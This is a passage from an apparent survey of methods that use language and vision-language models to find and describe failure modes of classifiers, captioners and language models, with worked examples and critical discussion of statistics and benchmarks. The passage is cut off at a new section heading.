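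These results are from 2024 and use an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images. An embedding model that separates electric from acoustic guitars more clearly could change the ranking on ImageNet in favour of contrast. It would not necessarily help with night scenes on ACDC, where the embedding correctly placed the hard and easy night images close together. It also would not add sentences to the list. The later benchmark *NEMO* criticises retrieval methods because they cannot describe failure modes outside a fixed collection of sentences.

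## Having language models write the descriptions

A language model can write the error descriptions itself, so nobody has to think of tunnels beforehand. It could propose something as specific as "headlights reflected in a wet tunnel wall", which few people would think to list. But it can just as easily write a plausible description that has nothing to do with the errors. It usually receives only a few dozen examples, and anything they share could be a coincidence. Most methods therefore test each proposed description on more data.

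### Comparing two collections of text

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used this pattern to describe how two collections of texts differ. On 54 tasks, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 produced a description similar to a human one 7 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 61 per cent after they trained the model for the task and added a second model that checked each proposal on more texts. A larger version of GPT-3 reached 76 per cent.

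The follow-up system, D5, also takes a goal, such as understanding a model's errors. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, designed it for any two collections, including the inputs a model got wrong and those it got right. It works in four steps:

1. D5 receives half of each collection. The other half is for people who later check the findings.
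2. GPT-3 reads the goal and a few random texts from each collection and lists possible differences. The system repeats this with other texts until it has 60 hypotheses.
3. Flan-T5, a smaller language model trained to imitate human judgements, estimates how certain it is that each hypothesis $h$ is true of each text $x$. This gives a number $T'(h,x)$ between 0 and 1.
4. D5 compares the averages for collections $A$ and $B$,

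$$V'(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in A} T'(h,x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in B} T'(h,x),$$

and drops the hypothesis if a t-test gives a probability above 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a difference.

For example, if 30 per cent of the wrongly answered inputs and 22 per cent of the others have an informal tone, $V'$ is 0.08. The goal matters because two collections can differ in many irrelevant ways. Zhong and colleagues rated 79 per cent of GPT-3's hypotheses as directly relevant when the prompt included the goal, compared with 52 per cent when it didn't.

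In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues compared two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, one trained on the MNLI dataset and the other on SNLI. D5 reported that slang and other informal language was more common among the MNLI sentences that only the SNLI model judged correctly. They suggest that the MNLI model does better on informal text because its training data cover more genres. But then informal language should be more common among the sentences that only the MNLI model judged correctly, so either the reported direction or the explanation must be wrong. A developer would need to know which is wrong to tell which model struggles with slang.

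### Comparing two sets of images

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the pattern to images with a system called VisDiff. A vision-language model, BLIP-2, writes captions for 20 random images from each set. GPT-4 compares the two lists of captions and proposes ten differences. After three rounds, CLIP scores how well each proposal fits every image in both sets. VisDiff ranks each proposal by the probability that a random image from the first set fits it better than a random image from the second, and discards proposals that fail a t-test at the 5 per cent level.

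Dunlap and colleagues also tried subtracting one set's average vector from the other's and having BLIP-2 put the result into words. This can work when one set has something the other lacks, as when subtracting ordinary images from clip art leaves "clip art". But "cat" minus "dog" isn't meaningful. They tested both methods on the 50 hardest of their 187 test pairs, which had subtle differences, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains. The first-ranked description scored 12 per cent with subtraction and 61 per cent with captions, according to an LLM judge that gave half credit for partial matches. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) presents a system for describing whole sets of images and also reports strong performance on this task.

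Dunlap and colleagues looked for failure modes by comparing photographs that two ResNet image classifiers both got wrong with photographs they got right. The two highest-ranked descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". The researchers then used an object detector to find images with people, and measured accuracy on classes where about half the images showed people. ResNet-50 was right on 67.24 per cent of images with people and 69.96 per cent of those without.

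The accuracies imply that people appear in about 52 per cent of ResNet-50's errors and 49 per cent of its correct answers. This difference is much smaller than those in the benchmark, where the described property is normally present throughout one set and absent from the other. When Dunlap and colleagues mixed the sets so that the property appeared in 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other, the first-ranked description was still right 49 per cent of the time. Even that gap is 40 percentage points, compared with 3 for the images with people, so the benchmark results provide little evidence of how well VisDiff finds failure modes.

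### When a true difference has little to do with failure

If a property is more common among a model's errors than among its correct answers, the model's accuracy on inputs with that property must be below its overall average. The gap may be small, so Csurka and colleagues require a margin. For ResNet-50, their default margin would be about 9 percentage points. Its accuracy on images with people is less than 2 points below its average, so the VisDiff finding is true but wouldn't qualify as a failure mode under LBEE.

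When the two sets aren't errors and correct answers, a difference between them may be unrelated to failure. ImageNetV2 is a newer collection of photographs meant to mirror ImageNet, yet models trained on ImageNet are 11 to 14 per cent less accurate on it. VisDiff's top description of how the new collection differed was "photos taken from Instagram", and Dunlap and colleagues conjecture that this change in photographic style may help explain the drop. But VisDiff had no information about which photographs the models misclassified. The models might handle Instagram photographs well and fail for some other reason. Testing this would require measuring their accuracy on such photographs separately.

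### Refining a description in a loop

A language model that receives only wrongly answered inputs can't tell which of their properties also occur elsewhere. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, found that first descriptions of difficult groups of texts often fitted other groups too. Their method uses one language model to write a description and another to test it:

1. An algorithm clusters the texts of each class by their embeddings. Clusters typically contain 10 to 60 texts. DISCERN keeps those on which the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate.
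2. GPT-3.5, the explainer, writes a one-line description of a cluster.
3. Mixtral, the evaluator, decides whether the description fits each text in the cluster and in the other clusters of the same class.
4. If the description fits more than 80 per cent of the texts inside the cluster and less than 20 per cent of those outside, DISCERN accepts it. Otherwise, GPT-3.5 receives examples of both, writes down why its description failed and tries again, for up to five rounds.

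Menon and Srivastava used one model to write the descriptions and another to evaluate them, because language models tend to favour their own output. They chose Mixtral as the evaluator because its decisions on ten clusters agreed best with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They didn't check its decisions directly against people's.

They tested DISCERN on three datasets with DistilBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier.

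| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Type of question | 2,000 | 58.5% |
| AG News | Topic of a news article | 1,500 | 75.8% |
| COVID Tweets | Sentiment of a tweet | 4,000 | 47.7% |

One difficult cluster in AG News contained articles about the regulation of internet telephony, cable companies' opposition to public broadband, and a judge who rejected a law on blocking websites. GPT-3.5's first description was "Sci/Tech news articles discuss legal and regulatory challenges in internet and technology sectors". The refined version was that legal and regulatory issues in these sectors "are debated in various news articles".

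Menon and Srivastava consider the mention of debate more precise, but the improvement seems small, since most articles about regulatory challenges also report a debate. Neither version explains why the classifier gets these articles wrong. Perhaps they resemble political or business news, but DISCERN's test can't show this because it checks only whether a description fits the cluster.

Refinement can also leave a description that fits poorly. For one cluster of tweets, it produced "Combatting price gouging and inflated prices during the COVID-19 crisis". The three tweets shown from the cluster are about a central bank losing control of the economy, the costs faced by people on social assistance, and food rationing as an alternative to higher prices. Only the last is clearly about prices. Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions to generate training data. Refined descriptions raised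 DistilBERT's accuracy by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points more than first drafts did, but first drafts did better on TREC when GPT-4 Turbo was the explainer.

### Finding errors without task labels

DISCERN needs correct answers to find the difficult clusters. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) avoids this by looking for inputs that a model wrongly treats as the same. Its system, MultiMon, examines the part of CLIP that turns text into vectors. Many image generators use this part to process the user's request. If CLIP gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" almost the same vector, the generator will probably draw the same picture for both, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

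MultiMon compares all pairs of sentences in a large collection, such as image captions. It selects the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those that DistilRoBERTa, a separate text-embedding model, places fairly far apart. GPT-4 then describes the general kinds of mistake these pairs suggest. It found 14, including failures to distinguish negated sentences, quantities and events at different times.

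GPT-4 then writes new pairs of sentences from each description. A pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity exceeds 0.88. For 12 of the 14 descriptions, at least half the pairs succeeded. Tong and colleagues also had four image generators draw pictures for 100 of the new pairs, and at least one picture was wrong for 80 per cent of them. The figure was about 20 per cent when they started from random pairs of captions instead of pairs that CLIP confuses.

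To test whether GPT-4 had already learned about CLIP's weaknesses in training, Tong and colleagues asked language models to name weaknesses without showing them the 150 pairs. The models found only two of the 14, and new pairs based on their descriptions succeeded 29.3 per cent of the time on average. The models therefore needed the examples to find most of the weaknesses and to describe them well.

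MultiMon relies on DistilRoBERTa to detect distinctions that CLIP misses, so a pair of sentences whose difference both models miss would never appear in the sample. DistilRoBERTa may also separate sentences that describe the same picture, such as "a nice house" and "a lovely house", in which case CLIP is right to treat them as similar. Because GPT-4 wrote the test pairs to provoke a particular error, the success rates don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter it.

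### Testing hypotheses about individual objects

A description of a whole image can be too coarse to explain an object detector's errors. If a detector misses one bicycle in a crowded street, most of the image has nothing to do with the error. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests hypotheses on individual regions, including correctly detected objects and errors.

GH-ESD gets its hypotheses from two sources. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a short description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. The method also has a vision-language model describe regions in a sample of images, and a language model turns recurring properties into further hypotheses. Another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, then receives each hypothesis together with the location of a region. The method takes the model's internal scores $z$ for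 answering "yes" and "no" and calculates how well hypothesis $h$ fits region $u$:

$$c^{(h)}(u) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as this score rises. It considers only regions with a score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a straight line to the errors in each of many overlapping windows. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. For example, it kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" but rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend.

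This rule is weak when windows are small, because a single error can produce a steep slope. Zhang and colleagues give five regions as an example of the minimum window size. If five regions have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and only the last is an error, the slope is 20, a hundred times the cut-off. The windows they used may have been wider, since one reported slope is 1.32. They also tried a test based on rank correlation, which measures whether errors and scores tend to rise together. It was about as accurate overall, so their results don't depend entirely on the steepest slope.

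GESD, a benchmark of more than 12,000 images, was built to evaluate the method. Three experts examined errors made by four object detectors and a segmentation model, and defined 21 failure patterns for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these patterns. The table shows object detection results in precision-at-K, the measure used on NICO++. HiBug and HiBug2 search combinations of tags, while FACTS could use only whole images.

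| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The advantage of written descriptions over tags is clearer when the outputs themselves are compared. According to an LLM judge, 74 per cent of GH-ESD's 102 descriptions matched a true pattern, and together they covered 90 per cent of the patterns. HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations. Of these, 36 per cent matched a true pattern, and together they covered 71 per cent of the patterns. A tag such as "occluded" can't express that a person is standing in front of a bicycle.

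GESD lacks the scattered errors that could mislead a method in a real collection, because Zhang and colleagues replaced all model predictions outside the defined patterns with correct answers. Even with this advantage, about a quarter of GH-ESD's descriptions didn't match any pattern. The benchmark may also favour failures that people expect. GH-ESD scored 0.62 on the top ten when it used only Gemini's list of likely difficulties, compared with 0.21 when it used only hypotheses from the images. Most of its success therefore came from general knowledge about what makes detection hard, which may be less helpful for finding a fault specific to one model.

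### Descriptions too broad to be wrong

Language models often write descriptions that fit almost anything, as GPT-3 did when it labelled groups of reviews "customer reviews". Comparing errors with correct answers rules out the broadest descriptions, but moderately broad ones are harder to rule out.

DISCERN's thresholds can accept a description that mostly fits articles outside the cluster it is meant to describe. In a class of 375 articles, about the number per class in its AG News experiment, a description of a difficult cluster of 30 would pass if it fit 25 articles inside the cluster and 68 outside. Nearly three quarters of the articles it fits would then be outside the cluster. If the classifier gets 60 per cent of the cluster wrong and 20 per cent of the rest, its error rate on all articles that fit the description is only 31 per cent, so the description would make the weakness look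 much milder than it is.

Evaluation methods can also reward vagueness. VisDiff's LLM judge gives half credit to "animals in the snow" when the right answer is "dogs in the snow". MultiMon's test is stricter because GPT-4 must use the description to produce new failures. For weaknesses that several language models had identified, GPT-4's descriptions produced successful pairs 80.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for GPT-3.5's. Tong and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the descriptions' detail and accuracy.

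### False findings from many tests

A method that tests many proposals can accept false ones by chance. If VisDiff tested 30 false proposals, and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, 1.5 would pass on average. With D5's stricter limit of 0.001, an average of 0.06 out of 60 false hypotheses would pass. DISCERN can also select clusters by chance, before it writes any descriptions. It requires only that a cluster have a higher error rate than the classifier has overall, and on AG News a random group of ten articles has about a 45 per cent chance of meeting that requirement.

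Testing proposals on the same examples used to write them makes chance findings more likely. Suppose half the images in each of two sets show people, but a random sample of 20 from each set happens to include 15 images with people from the first and five from the second. The language model then proposes "people" as a difference. If each set has 100 images and the other 80 are evenly split, the totals are 55 and 45, so the test would show a difference of 10 percentage points, while a fresh sample would show none on average. With 10,000 images per set, the same sample would produce a difference of only 0.1 percentage points. VisDiff tests its proposals on all images, including those GPT-4 used to write them, so the problem is most serious when a model has made few errors.

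D5's reserved half of the data allows a fairer check. From 3,296 findings, Zhong and colleagues picked 21 that were relevant and likely to hold up, and had people judge them on texts that D5 hadn't used. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It sorts the $m$ probabilities from the tests, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and accepts the first $k$ findings, where $k$ is the largest number for which

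$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

With $m = 21$ and $q = 0.10$, a single accepted finding would need a p-value below about 0.005, but if 13 are accepted, the thirteenth only needs one below about 0.062. Thirteen findings passed, and about one of them may be false. The other eight aren't necessarily false, since each check used fewer than 200 texts and could have missed a small difference. But all 21 had already passed D5's own test, and Zhong and colleagues had chosen them as likely to succeed, so the unchecked findings are probably less reliable.

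A strict statistical threshold also can't correct for a model that misjudges the texts. Flan-T5's judgments gave a difference of 0.24 in informal language, whereas human judgments gave 0.08. For complaints about legroom in airline reviews, the figures were 0.38 and 0.16. With thousands of texts, a consistent mistake by Flan-T5 can produce an extremely small p-value.

GH-ESD's rank-correlation test remained stable when Zhang and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is some evidence that its results aren't mainly due to testing many hypotheses. The best protection is still to test descriptions on new inputs. A developer with only 60 errors may not want to set half of them aside, but could collect or generate new inputs that fit the description and check whether the model fails on those too.

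## Explaining faults in generated text and agent runs

A single written answer can reflect a misreading of the question, contain a false statement, skip a step and end in the wrong format, whereas an image classifier's error is always a wrong class. A developer who knows only which kinds of question go badly can't tell which of these faults occurred, so methods for generated text usually describe the output, either instead of the input or alongside it.

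### One wrong answer, two descriptions

In an invented example, a shop sells pens at £1.20 each and takes 25 per cent off orders of ten or more. A language model has to work out the price of 12 pens, which is £10.80. The model writes that 12 × 1.20 is 13.40 and that 25 per cent of 13.40 is 3.35, and concludes that the pens cost £3.35.

A description of the input, such as "a word problem with several steps and a percentage", may help a user decide when to distrust the model, but it fits a correct answer to the same question equally well. A description of the fault would be "multiplies 12 by 1.20 incorrectly" or "gives the discount instead of the price". Both are true, and the developer needs both, because a calculator would correct the multiplication but the model would still answer with the discount, £3.60.

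In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) argue that the question alone isn't enough to diagnose a failure. A right answer is evidence that the model has the skill the question tests, but a wrong answer can have causes unrelated to that skill. They examined errors on three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning (MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA) and judged that about 44 per cent had little to do with reasoning. These included miscalculations, miscounts and missing parts of the answer. The figure would be lower if miscalculations counted as reasoning errors, but a hard physics question clearly isn't meant to test whether the model leaves out part of the answer.

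SEEED, the system for chatbot dialogues, also sorts faults in outputs, but it learns from labelled errors of some known types. Other methods start without a list of error types.

### Diagnosing outputs one at a time

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the kind of error report a person would write after reading a sample of outputs. The method first selects the outputs that scored badly on the task's usual measure. For each one, the language model receives the user's input, the output, a reference answer and any documents the system retrieved. It writes an analysis and then states the most important issue in one or two sentences. The prompt contains no list of possible issues, so the issue may be in the output, a retrieved document or even the scoring.

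The second step groups these statements with what Chirkova and colleagues call a cumulative algorithm. It goes through the issues in order and keeps a running report of issue types, each with a name, a description and a count. For every issue after the first, the language model either matches it to an existing type, which adds one to that type's count, or writes a name and description for a new type, which starts with a count of one.

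The table follows the algorithm through four invented issues, starting with the pens.

| Issue | Decision | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates 12 × 1.20 as 13.40 | New type | Multiplication error: 1 |
| Gives the number of apples sold, not the number left | New type | Multiplication error: 1; Wrong quantity reported: 1 |
| Gives the length of the whole trip, not of the return leg | Existing type | Multiplication error: 1; Wrong quantity reported: 2 |
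| Adds 15 and 27 and gets 32 | New type | Multiplication error: 1; Wrong quantity reported: 2; Addition error: 1 |

If the language model had named the first type "Arithmetic error", the fourth issue would have been grouped under it. The algorithm never merges or splits existing types, so an early name can affect all later counts. The report also omits the second fault in the answer about the pens because the method keeps only one issue per output.

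Chirkova and colleagues tested the diagnoses on 297 outputs from 12 datasets, which covered translation, school maths, rewriting toxic sentences, pizza orders and several kinds of question answering. They annotated the issue in each output themselves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether a model's diagnosis matched theirs. Diagnoses from the three best models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, matched in 65 to 69 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5. These figures are approximate because, in a check on 50 cases, strong commercial models agreed with a person only about 85 to 90 per cent of the time on whether two diagnoses matched.

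The match rate varied widely between datasets. GPT-4o's diagnoses matched for 94 per cent of the pizza orders and 88 per cent of the maths problems, but for only 19 per cent of the answers to questions from lifestyle forums. The annotators also skipped outputs with more than one issue, to avoid ambiguity, so the scores don't measure how well the method handles an answer like the one about the pens.

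Some of the wrong diagnoses were illogical. In one case, the system had to name the owner of an Instagram account, and the scoring required its answer to contain the reference answer word for word. The reference was in Russian, but the system wrote the name in English. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the answer, although extra words can't cause this kind of match to fail. In another case, the question was ambiguous and both answers were correct, but GPT-4o reported only that a required term was missing. Other mismatches were more about wording. An annotator wrote that the system had reached its length limit and stopped too early, while GPT-4o wrote that the answer was incomplete. Chirkova and colleagues consider both descriptions correct.

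They compared the groups with the annotators' groups using the adjusted Rand index,

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - E[R]}{1 - E[R]},$$

where $R$ is the share of pairs of issues that both groupings treat alike, either by putting them together or by keeping them apart, and $E[R]$ is the share expected by chance. If two groupings agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance would give 75 per cent, the index is 0.2. Identical groupings score 1.

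| Method | Real issues | Synthetic issues |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| All issues in one prompt, GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Cumulative, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| All issues in one prompt, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| K-means on embeddings | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The synthetic issues are rewordings of a fixed set, so there is a clear right answer. With GPT-4o, the single prompt handled 100 of them perfectly, but its score fell to 0.05 with 1,000. The cumulative algorithm was more robust. On the real issues, every method was close to chance. Wrong diagnoses only partly explain this, since GPT-4o scored 0.04 on the maths problems despite diagnosing most of them correctly. People can reasonably group the same faults differently. For the pizza orders, the cumulative algorithm merged an annotator's "wrong topping" and "wrong variables" into "entity mislabeling".

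A report can still be useful if its largest group is right. For biomedical questions, the annotator attributed 12 of the 27 failures to answers not matching the reference word for word, and GPT-4o put 13 under a similar heading. A developer reading either report would check the scoring before changing the model. But the counts for smaller groups are about as uncertain as the category sizes that Errudite's users tried to reproduce.

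### From free labels to layered categories

ErrorMap, the method of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, also diagnoses each wrong answer separately, but with a more detailed procedure. The language model receives the question, the wrong answer, a reference if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement and quotes the relevant passage. It then identifies the first major error and gives it a short title in its own words, such as "Causal Misinterpretation".

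ErrorMap looks for the first error because later steps usually build on it. This works well when a wrong number carries through an otherwise sound calculation. In the answer about the pens, however, the first error is the multiplication, so the counts would omit the separate, later mistake of reporting the discount. If a model often ends its answers with the wrong quantity, ErrorMap will undercount that mistake whenever there is an earlier error.

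To build the categories, a language model reads up to 500 titles at a time, and how often each occurs, and proposes no more than 25 categories. It revises them as it reads more batches, then reviews the final list. The method then assigns every error to a category and can repeat the process within each one, for up to three layers by default. "Computation error" might divide into errors with fractions and errors with units.

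ErrorMap has no predefined list of categories, but its prompts restrict what the categories can be. Each name must identify a skill that the model failed to show and must not mention a subject area, so "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge" should become "Factual Error". A model that gets anatomy wrong but history right would therefore appear simply to make factual errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recover some of this detail by comparing the categories with the subjects of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, they found a disproportionate number of factual errors in health, more than in history.

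The prompts also forbid a category called "Other". MMLU-Pro had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand and put 10 per cent in that category. ErrorMap produced five categories with a similar distribution but no "Other", so some errors that people found hard to classify may have ended up in categories that don't fit them well.

### When discovered categories become fixed

ErrorMap derives new categories for each set of errors, which makes results from different runs hard to compare. "Reasoning error" may have a wider meaning in one run than in the next, so a change in its share needn't reflect a change in the model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore ran ErrorMap once on a broad sample and kept the resulting categories, which they call ErrorAtlas. The sample contained about 10 per cent of the failures for each combination of model and dataset, or roughly 7,000 failures from 83 models and 35 datasets.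 The datasets cover general knowledge, medicine, tables, code and tool use.

ErrorAtlas has 17 top-level categories. The most common are logical reasoning errors, missing required elements and computation errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider missing required elements understudied. This category includes answers that are otherwise correct but ignore part of the question or one of its constraints.

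They report that the categories cover 95.2 per cent of the sampled failures. But high coverage is easy to reach with broad categories, and "logical reasoning error" and "factual error" could fit a large share of all wrong answers. In a second test, an LLM judge was given each error with its assigned category and another chosen at random, and it preferred the assigned one 92 per cent of the time. A random alternative is usually easy to reject, however. An error assigned to "logical reasoning error" would be paired with "incomplete reasoning", probably the most similar category, only about one time in 16. The test is therefore weak evidence that the judge can separate similar categories, and how reliably judges assign failure categories is a wider problem.

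Applying ErrorAtlas to a new model means assigning the model's errors to the existing categories without creating new ones. ErrorAtlas is then a list of predefined error types, like the five categories of wrong answer given to GPT-4o in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*. The list came from observed failures instead of someone's expectations, which is a good reason to trust it more, but it reflects the models and tasks in the sample. If a new model fails in a way that none of the 83 sampled models did, the judge has to choose the nearest category or declare that none fits.

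Ashury-Tahan and colleagues plan to update ErrorAtlas periodically. Each update could add new kinds of failure, but the new counts wouldn't be comparable with older ones unless someone sorted the older failures again. Fixed categories are better for tracking known faults over time. A developer who wants to learn what is wrong with a new model should start with ErrorMap, or at least read the cases that don't fit ErrorAtlas well.

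### Tool calls and agent runs

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a booking system and reading their results. ErrorAtlas covers some agent errors, because its sample includes the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that requires models to call software functions. One of its 17 categories, "Tool/API Usage Error", covers missing, wrong or unnecessary calls. No category is specific to errors that occur over longer runs, such as repeating an action that has already failed or losing track of the goal.

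In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest train on Friday. The agent searches for trains on Thursday, books the cheapest one, receives a confirmation with Thursday's date and tells the user the train is booked for Friday. The wrong date in the search could count as a tool error or as "Specification Misinterpretation", whose definition covers both misunderstood requirements and wrongly formatted parameters. Overlooking the date on the confirmation fits "Error Detection Failure", and the final message is a factual error.

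The first major error is the search, but a developer might reasonably start with the confirmation, because an agent that checked it would notice a wrong date whatever the cause. Agents can also recover from early mistakes because they get feedback from tools. If this agent had noticed the date and rebooked, the wrong search would have been harmless. The first error in a long run is therefore weaker evidence of what made the run fail than the first error in a short calculation.

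### Searching for new failures

All these methods describe failures that somebody has already collected. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also generates new ones. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark and has a language model write more in one of two ways. A "macro" step looks for a topic unlike those already covered, and a "micro" step slightly changes a question already in the search. The model that writes the questions can search the web and run Python code to establish the right answer.

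ProbeLLM arranges the questions in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique for dividing a limited number of trials between promising and little-explored branches. At each branching point $u$, it follows the branch $v$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $N$ counts the trials so far, $E$ counts the failures among them and $\beta$ sets the weight of exploration. Suppose 22 trials have passed through a point, with 12 failures in 20 trials on one branch and one failure in two trials on the other. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first branch scores 0.80 and the second 1.12. The search therefore tries the second branch next, even though its failure rate is lower so far, because two trials are too few to judge it.

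ProbeLLM then groups the failures. GPT-5.2 writes a short account of how each wrong answer differs from the right one, and an embedding model turns the question and this account into a single vector. Questions on the same topic can end up in different groups if the model fails on them in different ways. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups failures whose vectors are densely packed and leaves isolated failures ungrouped.

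To describe a cluster, a language model receives a few failures from its centre and some from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the model being studied answered correctly. For example, one cluster might contain failures to convert temperature differences from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Told that one day is 18 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than another and asked for the difference in Celsius, the studied model first subtracts 32 and answers −7.8 instead of 10. Seen alone, these failures could be described as an inability to convert temperatures. If the most similar success is a correct conversion of 68 degrees Fahrenheit to 20 degrees Celsius, the description has to be narrower, such as "treats a temperature difference as a temperature".

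LBEE's contrasting methods also compare failures with similar successes, but ProbeLLM's language model can read the individual cases and describe the difference in its own words. The model sees only a handful of pairs, so it may describe a difference that is specific to those examples.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 trials on each of five benchmarks. The models answered 31 to 90 per cent of the generated questions incorrectly, depending on the model and benchmark. As with MultiMon's success rates, these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Llama 3.1 8B answered 71 to 90 per cent of ProbeLLM's questions incorrectly, compared with 38 to 67 per cent of those from AutoDetect, an earlier system for finding weaknesses.

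ProbeLLM also produced more clusters than the failures on the existing benchmarks did:

| Model tested | Clusters, existing benchmarks | Clusters, ProbeLLM | Average size, existing benchmarks | Average size, ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 | 60 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 | 114 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 | 25 | 11 |

Huang and colleagues interpret the larger number of small clusters as a more detailed and varied picture of the models' weaknesses. The search may account for some of the difference, because its micro steps create variants of the same question, and near-copies tend to cluster together. A cluster may therefore contain one weakness tested in many ways, which is useful, or only one difficult question reworded many times. For the five models whose ungrouped failures Huang and colleagues report, between 32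 and 51 per cent of the failures were in no cluster and so received no description.

The number of clusters also varies with the setup. In a comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had 16 clusters and GPT-5.2 had five, which suggests that the newer model has fewer distinct weaknesses. But GPT-5.2 had ten clusters both when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and when Llama 3.3 70B did.

Five annotators with a background in computer science checked samples of the results. They judged 93.6 per cent of the reference answers correct and agreed with GPT-5.2's marking in every case they reviewed. Wrong reference answers can account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent failures. If 6.4 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, and a model with a measured error rate of 31 per cent answered all of those questions correctly, about a fifth of its apparent failures would be due to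 wrong reference answers.

The annotators rated the descriptions 4.27 out of 5 for faithfulness to the cases and 4.37 for specificity. But they saw only failures from the cluster, so their ratings can't show how often the model succeeds on other questions that fit the description. MultiMon's test on newly written inputs was more demanding.

A search of this kind can also learn from its results. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a questioner, rewarding it for valid and varied questions that a vision-language model got wrong. The model failed on 47.6 per cent of the questioner's valid questions, compared with 39.9 per cent for the best method without such training.

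### Recurring errors in image captions

For image captions, a useful description should state both what the caption gets wrong and which images it happens with. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes chest X-ray reports and wrongly mentions an enlarged heart when the patient has a pacemaker. The two often occur together, so the error sounds plausible and is easy to miss. The method looks for such pairs in thousands of captioned images and doesn't need correct captions for comparison.

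Symbal first splits the captions into sentences and clusters those with similar meanings. For ordinary photographs, a vision-language model checks each sentence against its image. Symbal picks the cluster whose sentences are wrong most often, and a language model names what those sentences have in common, such as "enlarged heart". In the second stage, Symbal takes all the images whose captions contain a sentence from that cluster and groups them by appearance. It picks the group in which those sentences are wrong most often and describes what the images share, such as "pacemaker".

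Varma and colleagues built 420 test datasets by inserting false statements into correct captions, mostly for images with a particular visual feature. Symbal identified both the false statement and the feature in 63.8 per cent of the datasets, counting each as found if it was among the method's top five guesses. The best alternative, a language model given a sample of the data in a single prompt, identified both in 17.1 per cent. The statement was much easier to find than the feature. For photographs, Symbal's first guess was right 92.8 per cent of the time for the statement and 49.7 per cent for the feature. For X-rays, the figures were 51.7 and 11.7 per cent.

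The inserted sentences may be easier to spot than a captioning model's own mistakes, so Varma and colleagues also applied Symbal to real captions. They checked each finding by comparing how often the false statement appears with and without the visual feature.

| Source of the captions | False mention of | More frequent when the image shows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | A handbag | A bus | 3.1 |
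| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Text | A sign | 4.6 |
| ShareGPT4V, a training dataset | A white tablecloth | A table | 17.2 |

The largest ratio is the least surprising, because a captioning model is unlikely to mention a tablecloth unless the image contains a table. Similarly, a model has more opportunities to misread text when the image contains a sign. A more informative comparison would include only the captions that mention a tablecloth or text, and measure how often they are wrong with and without the table or sign. The link between handbags and buses is more interesting because an image of a bus need not contain a handbag. But buses tend to appear in busy streets, so the model may be responding to the people on the pavement, and might still mention a handbag if the bus were removed from the image.

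## Whether a description names the cause

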